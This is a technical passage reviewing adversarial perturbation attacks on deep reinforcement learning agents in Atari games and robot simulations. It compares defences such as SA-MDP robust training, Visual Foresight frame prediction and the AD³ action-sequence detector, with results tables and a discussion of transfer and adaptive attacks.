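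A direct test would replace an agent's perturbed actions with the same number of random wrong ones. If the return fell just as far, the task's sensitivity to mistakes would explain the damage. The closest evidence comes from James Bond, where varied wrong actions removed 10% of the possible return and a steady push towards one action removed 61%. The damage therefore depended on which mistakes the agent made, at least in that game.

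## Defences and how they fared

A defender can change how the policy learns, check each frame before the policy acts on it, or watch the agent's actions for signs of an attack. Tekgul and Marchal tested a defence of each kind on agents playing Atari games. Like most tests of defences, theirs used perturbations computed from the target's own weights, so the results don't apply directly to transfer attacks.

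### Training the policy to keep its action

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models the attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). The attacker replaces the agent's view of the true state s with a state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), usually every state within ε of s. The agent chooses its action from ŝ, but the environment transitions from s.

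A policy that is optimal without an attacker can do worse under attack than one that picks actions at random. In one example with three states and two actions, the attacker can present any state as any other. The optimal policy has a discounted return of 100 without an attacker, but the attacker can reduce this to 0 by making it choose the wrong action in every state. The random policy has a return of 50 with or without the attacker, because its actions don't depend on the state it is shown.

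They also prove a limit on how much return the strongest attacker can remove from a policy π:

loss ≤ α · maxₛ max_{ŝ∈B(s)} D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R|

D_TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, and max|R| is the largest reward available in one step. At γ = 0.99 with rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, while the most an agent could lose is 100. The limit is therefore informative only if the distance stays below about 0.005 in every state, but it does show that training should keep this distance small.

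For a DQN agent, this distance is 0 if the preferred action stays the same and 1 if it changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

R(θ) = Σₛ max{ max_{ŝ∈B(s)} max_{a≠a*} [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

Here a* is the action the agent prefers in the true state, and c is a small positive constant. The bracket is positive when some perturbation makes the agent prefer another action. Training lowers it until the agent prefers a* by at least c under the worst perturbation, and then the penalty has no further effect. In the linear example from the first section, the attack at ε = 0.1 turned a preference of 0.12 into −0.02, so the bracket is 0.02. With c = 0.01, training could satisfy the penalty by raising the preference to 0.15, or by keeping it at 0.12 and shrinking the weights until their absolute values summed to 1.1 instead of 1.4.

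The worst ŝ is hard to find. One version of the method searches for it with PGD, which may miss it. The other uses a convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear units with simpler bounds and gives an upper limit on the bracketed expression for all perturbations within ε. If that limit is below zero, no such perturbation can change the action on that frame, and the action counts as certified.

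For agents with continuous actions, the penalty is the largest change that a perturbation within ε can cause in the action itself.

The table gives each agent's average return over 50 episodes, without an attack and under a 10-step PGD attack (ε = 1/255) computed using that agent's own weights.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 → −21.0 | 34.0 → 0.0 | 1,308 → 56 |
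| DQN with half the training frames attacked | 10.1 → −21.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| SA-MDP with PGD search | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
| SA-MDP with convex relaxation | 21.0 → 21.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

Just exposing the agent to attacks during training was worse than no defence, because it lowered the clean score and the agent still collapsed under attack. The convex version lost almost no score. It certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98% in Bank Heist and 48% in Road Runner. A certificate covers every perturbation within the bound, however the attacker computed it, so it also covers transferred perturbations within that bound.

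Protection was less complete on simulated robots. In Walker2d, the strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary PPO agent's return from 4,620 to 914 and an SA-MDP agent's return from 4,912 to 2,468.

### Acting on a predicted frame

Visual Foresight leaves the policy unchanged and checks its input. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, add a network that predicts the current frame from the previous frames and the actions the agent took. At each step:

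1. the predictor produces its own version of the current frame;
2. the policy computes action probabilities for both the observed and the predicted frame;
3. the detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities;
4. if the total exceeds a threshold H, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead of the observed one.

Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the predicted frame, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the observed one. The total difference is 1.4 out of a possible 2, so the detector would probably flag the frame and the agent would favour the first action.

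Visual Foresight needs no examples of attacks, but it assumes that a perturbation made to fool the policy has little effect on the frame predictor, even though the earlier frames the predictor uses may also be perturbed. In tests on DQN agents in five Atari games, it detected FGSM, iterated FGSM and Carlini–Wagner perturbations with ε = 0.003 better than three detectors designed for image classifiers. It kept working through 200 consecutive attacked frames, and the agents retained much of their score even when the attacker perturbed a large share of frames.

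Detection got worse when the predictor was less accurate, so Lin and colleagues recommend the method for games and controlled indoor robotics, where the next frame is fairly predictable.

### Looking for unusual sequences of actions

The Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³), which Tekgul and Marchal designed, ignores the images. It relies on how regularly a trained agent follows one action with another. In Pong, the defender first runs 12 episodes without an attacker and estimates the probability of each action given the one before it. During a later episode, AD³ keeps a running estimate of the same probabilities and measures how far they have moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

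D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) ln[ p(a)/q(a) ]

An agent that has just moved up might normally move up again 80% of the time and take each of two other actions 10% of the time. If those rates change to 30%, 40% and 30%, the divergence is 0.59. If they stay the same, it is 0.

The threshold comes from another 24 clean episodes. In Pong it is the highest divergence in any of them, while in some other settings it is a lower percentile, such as the 90th. AD³ ignores the first 400 steps, when the estimate is still unstable, and then checks windows of 200 steps. The alarm rule also uses a setting, r = 0.9, which the paper describes as a percentage by which the divergence exceeds the threshold. It could also be the share of the window that must be above the threshold.

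Tekgul and Marchal report precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacked episodes detected) instead of false-alarm rates. The results are for their five attacks at ε = 0.01:

- In Pong, AD³ detected every attack on DQN, A2C and PPO agents and raised no false alarms.
- In Freeway, it raised no false alarms but missed some attacks in 3 of 15 combinations of agent and attack. Its worst recall was 0.5, against OSFW on the PPO agent.
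- In Breakout, its precision on the DQN agent was 0.7 for four of the attacks, with perfect recall. For OSFW(U), both precision and recall were 0.2.

If the test contained as many clean episodes as attacked ones, a precision of 0.7 with perfect recall would mean false alarms in about four out of ten clean episodes. Breakout is difficult because an attacked agent can lose within 112 steps, before the estimate settles. The figures may also be optimistic, because Tekgul and Marchal chose the settings for each agent and game by how well those settings separated attacked episodes from clean ones, whereas a defender would have to choose them before seeing the attack.

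In Pong, AD³ cannot raise an alarm until about 27 seconds into the game. By then, an agent losing points as fast as the one Xiao and colleagues attacked would be about 11 points behind.

### Five attacks on defended Pong and Freeway agents

Tekgul and Marchal ran the same five attacks on DQN agents defended by SA-MDP or Visual Foresight. The table gives average returns over ten episodes. Undefended agents averaged −19.8 or less in Pong and 4.0 or less in Freeway under every attack.

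| Game, ε | Defence | No attack | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 0.01 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 0.01 | SA-MDP | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, 0.02 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.7 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −20.5 |
| Pong, 0.02 | SA-MDP | 21.0 | −14.6 | −20.5 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 0.05 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −21.0 |
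| Pong, 0.05 | SA-MDP | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, 0.01 | Visual Foresight | 32.0 | 32.6 | 24.1 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 20.9 |
| Freeway, 0.01 | SA-MDP | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Freeway, 0.02 | Visual Foresight | 32.0 | 32.6 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 4.4 |
| Freeway, 0.02 | SA-MDP | 30.0 | 29.8 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 30.0 |
| Freeway, 0.05 | Visual Foresight | 32.0 | 32.6 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
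| Freeway, 0.05 | SA-MDP | 30.0 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

In Pong, SA-MDP agents were trained to resist perturbations only up to ε = 1/255, or about 0.004. They withstood attacks at ε = 0.01, about two and a half times that bound, but failed at 0.02, about five times it. Tekgul and Marchal report that training for a larger bound led to poor performance, so a defender cannot simply raise it.

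Visual Foresight fully restored the score under FGSM at every bound. Tekgul and Marchal also call it effective against UAP-S, but at ε = 0.01 in Pong it only raised the average return from −21 to 0.7, which is nearly a draw. They may have judged it by games lost, since they report that the defended agent lost none of its ten games under UAP-S. The average return doesn't quite fit that report, because ten completed wins would average at least 1. Some games may have stopped at a time limit, or the two figures may come from different runs.

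Visual Foresight failed against OSFW and OSFW(U) in Pong at every bound, possibly because these attacks add a fixed pattern to frame after frame. A predictor that copies the unchanging background into the frame it predicts might copy the pattern too, whereas FGSM's pattern changes with the state. Tekgul and Marchal did not test this explanation.

Tekgul and Marchal do not directly say whose weights the attacker copied in these tests. For SA-MDP, the attacker probably copied the defended agent's own weights. SA-MDP agents see one frame at a time, and the paper notes that UAP-S and UAP-O therefore become the same attack. This follows only if the perturbations were computed on the one-frame network. Visual Foresight does not change the policy's weights, so an attacker who copies the policy has the right weights but no knowledge of the frame predictor.

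SA-MDP's perfect results at ε = 0.01 are encouraging for a defender facing a transfer attack, because perturbations computed on another policy usually do less damage than those computed on the target. Its failure in Pong at ε = 0.02 doesn't show that a transferred attack would also succeed there. Transferred attacks may be harder for AD³ to detect than white-box ones, because it missed attacks mainly when they changed few actions, and a transferred perturbation will often change fewer.

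### Why a defence needs a transfer test

A white-box test can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a gradient attack can miss a harmful perturbation within ε if the defended policy's gradient does not lead to it. A transfer attack may still find that perturbation by using a surrogate's gradient.

Suppose the target in the linear example rounded every input to the nearest 0.1 before using it. A tiny change to an input would then almost never change the output, so the gradient would be zero nearly everywhere and white-box FGSM would not change the input. But the perturbation computed on the surrogate moves each input by a full 0.1, which still lowers the target's preference by 0.10. If the preference had been 0.08, the transferred attack would change the action and the white-box attack would not.

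Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* that training itself can hide gradients in a similar way. They used reinforcement learning to train image classifiers, not agents, to label small photographs. The network picks a label, partly at random, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. They compared these networks with others of the same design trained in the usual way, on the correct labels. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set. In the transferred attack, the surrogate was a conventionally trained network without adversarial training.

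| Training of the target | No attack | PGD on the target's own weights | PGD on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 90.7% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 55.8% | 8.29% |
| Reinforcement learning with adversarial training | 87.6% | 48.6% | 30.88% |

(For the first row, the surrogate is the same kind of network as the target.)

Transferred perturbations removed nearly all of the advantage that reinforcement learning appeared to give the classifier in the white-box test, where it was more than ten times as accurate as the conventional network. The PGD attack made little progress on the network trained by reinforcement learning because the gradients were about a sixth as large and the attack kept reversing direction. The cosine between successive gradients fell as low as −0.2, compared with about 0.8 on the conventional network. A stronger white-box attack that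 adapts its steps also removed the advantage, leaving 16.7% accuracy against 15.4% for the conventional network. Adversarial training did help against transfer, because it made the harmful perturbations themselves less effective.

The PGD tests allowed large perturbations, with an L2 limit of 7.0, equivalent to changing each of an image's 3,072 values by about 0.13. The finding also can't apply unchanged to agents, which explore while they learn yet usually collapse under FGSM. It does show why a defended agent's high score under a white-box attack isn't enough to establish that it would survive a transferred one.

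The attacker's choice of surrogate also affects how well a defence appears to work. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers. Against defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, attacks from undefended surrogates raised the error rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points, while those from defended surrogates raised it by 7 to 9. For one momentum-based attack, switching to a defended surrogate changed the rise in error rate from 3.4 to 17.2 points. Undefended surrogates were far more effective than defended ones against undefended targets.

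Among defended surrogates, however, a surrogate's resistance to white-box attacks did not predict how well its perturbations transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across the nine attacks. Each was based on ten surrogates, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Zou and colleagues' results fit this pattern with one qualification. Their most damaging surrogate for the adversarially trained reinforcement learning classifier was also adversarially trained, but by the conventional method, and it cut accuracy to 22.6%. A surrogate trained exactly as the target was left accuracy at 46.9%, presumably because its gradients were too unreliable to produce good perturbations. A good transfer test should therefore include defended surrogates with usable gradients as well as ordinary ones.

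### Defended agents attacked through a surrogate

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, tested a defended agent in this way. They trained DQN agents with random noise in the network's weights. Each noisy weight has the form

θ = μ + σ · ξ

where ξ is random and training adjusts both μ and σ. The noise replaces the random actions that DQN normally uses to explore, and they hoped it would also make one agent's weaknesses less like another's.

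Behzadan and Munir compared noisy and ordinary agents in Enduro, Assault and a third Atari game, using FGSM perturbations limited to 1/255. For the black-box attack, they computed the perturbations on a replica of the target. The noisy agents lost less of their performance in all three games under both white-box and black-box attacks, and Behzadan and Munir describe the improvement under black-box attack as significant.

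This is direct evidence that a defence can reduce damage from transfer, but the results appear only as curves, and the experiment had just two agents of each kind per game. It is also unclear whether the replica of a noisy agent had noisy weights. If the replica was an ordinary DQN, the classifier results suggest that an attacker who trained a noisy one might do better.

Korkmaz's results are less encouraging. Perturbations computed on an ordinary double DQN policy also harmed SA-DDQN agents, which train with the SA-MDP penalty. This is consistent with the certificates because Korkmaz limited the L2 norm, so individual pixels could change by far more than the 1/255 covered by the training. Protection against one kind of small perturbation therefore need not extend to another, even when the attacker has never seen the defended policy. Simple rotations and shifts, which require no surrogate,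 also defeated adversarially trained agents.

Training on noisy screens gave incomplete protection too, since Inkawhich and colleagues' noise-trained agents still lost return to transferred perturbations.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a standard attack may fail against one designed with that defence in mind. The RADIAL-trained Pong agent, for example, withstood FGSM but not 20-step PGD.

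The choice of loss can matter as much as the number of steps. Many attacks on robots lower the critic's value estimate for the perturbed state. Zhang and colleagues point out that this estimate applies to the state the robot appears to be in, not to what happens when it acts on that false reading in its true state. In their Robust Sarsa attack, the attacker observes the target acting and trains a new Q-network for its fixed policy, with a penalty that stops small changes in the action from distorting the Q-values. The attacker then looks for the perturbation that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest value in the true state.

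Zhang and colleagues' SA-MDP agent for Hopper, trained with the convex relaxation, scored 3,704 without an attack and 3,698 under the critic-based attack at ε = 0.075. The Robust Sarsa attack reduced its score to 1,236. Testing with only the critic-based attack would have made the defence look almost perfect. Robust Sarsa uses the target policy's gradient, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it with a surrogate policy instead.

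*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposes training the agent against an adversary that adapts to it. Training alternates between fixing the agent while the adversary learns the perturbations that most lower its return, and fixing the adversary while the agent learns to perform better under those perturbations. The paper also considers policies that use past observations, which can in principle help an agent notice when the current observation is inconsistent with them.

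Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about Visual Foresight. An attacker who did know could start early, so that the predictor worked from perturbed frames, or choose perturbations that also made the predictor produce a misleading frame. Lin and colleagues thought the second method unlikely to work, because they knew of no frame predictor that could output adversarial examples for another network. Later results from Inkawhich and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since perturbations computed on a frame predictor lowered agents' scores. A policy and a frame predictor can evidently share weaknesses, although those perturbations transferred from predictor to policy, and Visual Foresight depends on perturbations not transferring from policy to predictor.

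The attacker could try to avoid AD³ by perturbing fewer frames. Tekgul and Marchal argue that this would make the attack less effective, but a few well-timed perturbations can do heavy damage, as in Li and colleagues' Pong example. No one has tested whether AD³ would detect such an attack.

A transfer attacker can adapt by using a defended surrogate, which may be free to obtain. Zhang and colleagues published their trained agents, and Tekgul and Marchal downloaded them for their tests. Keeping the defence secret also offers little protection, at least for classifiers. In Fenaux and colleagues' game-theoretic analysis, telling the attacker whether the model was defended raised the error rate by at most about one percentage point.

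### What defending costs

The table lists what the three defences require and the clean returns from Tekgul and Marchal's tests. The undefended agents scored 21 in Pong and 34 in Freeway.

| Defence | Before deployment | While the agent runs | Clean return, Pong | Clean return, Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP | a worst-case search or bound for the states in each training batch | nothing extra | 21 | 30 |
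| Visual Foresight | 1,000,000 frames of play per game and a trained frame predictor | one frame prediction and a second pass through the policy | 21 | 32 |
| AD³ | 36 clean episodes, plus tuning | action counts and one divergence per step | unchanged until an alarm | unchanged until an alarm |

SA-MDP takes more computation per update than ordinary training but doesn't need more play. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of Atari agent for 6 million frames. A PGD search with K steps would add roughly K forward and backward passes to each update, while the convex relaxation slows the calculation by a constant factor. The defender also has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried weights from a list of six for their PPO agents, which could mean six training runs to obtain one agent.

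The million frames for Visual Foresight amount to about 18.5 hours of play at 15 frames a second. While recording these frames, the agent takes a random action 30% of the time, which is harmless in an emulator but might not be on a physical robot.

SA-MDP's loss of four points in Freeway comes from the defence rather than the attacks, since the agent scored 30 with or without them at ε = 0.01. Robust training doesn't always lower the clean score. In Humanoid, the SA-MDP agent scored 6,624 without an attack, compared with 5,271 for the ordinary PPO agent, and still scored 6,074 under the strongest attack.

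AD³ has little effect on the clean score, but a false alarm can end an episode. Tekgul and Marchal report that it cut the loss rate in Pong to zero under all five attacks at ε = 0.01 and 0.02. The rate was zero because they did not count a game as lost if the agent suspended it after an alarm. Suspending a Pong game does no harm, but an agent driving a car would need a safe way to stop.
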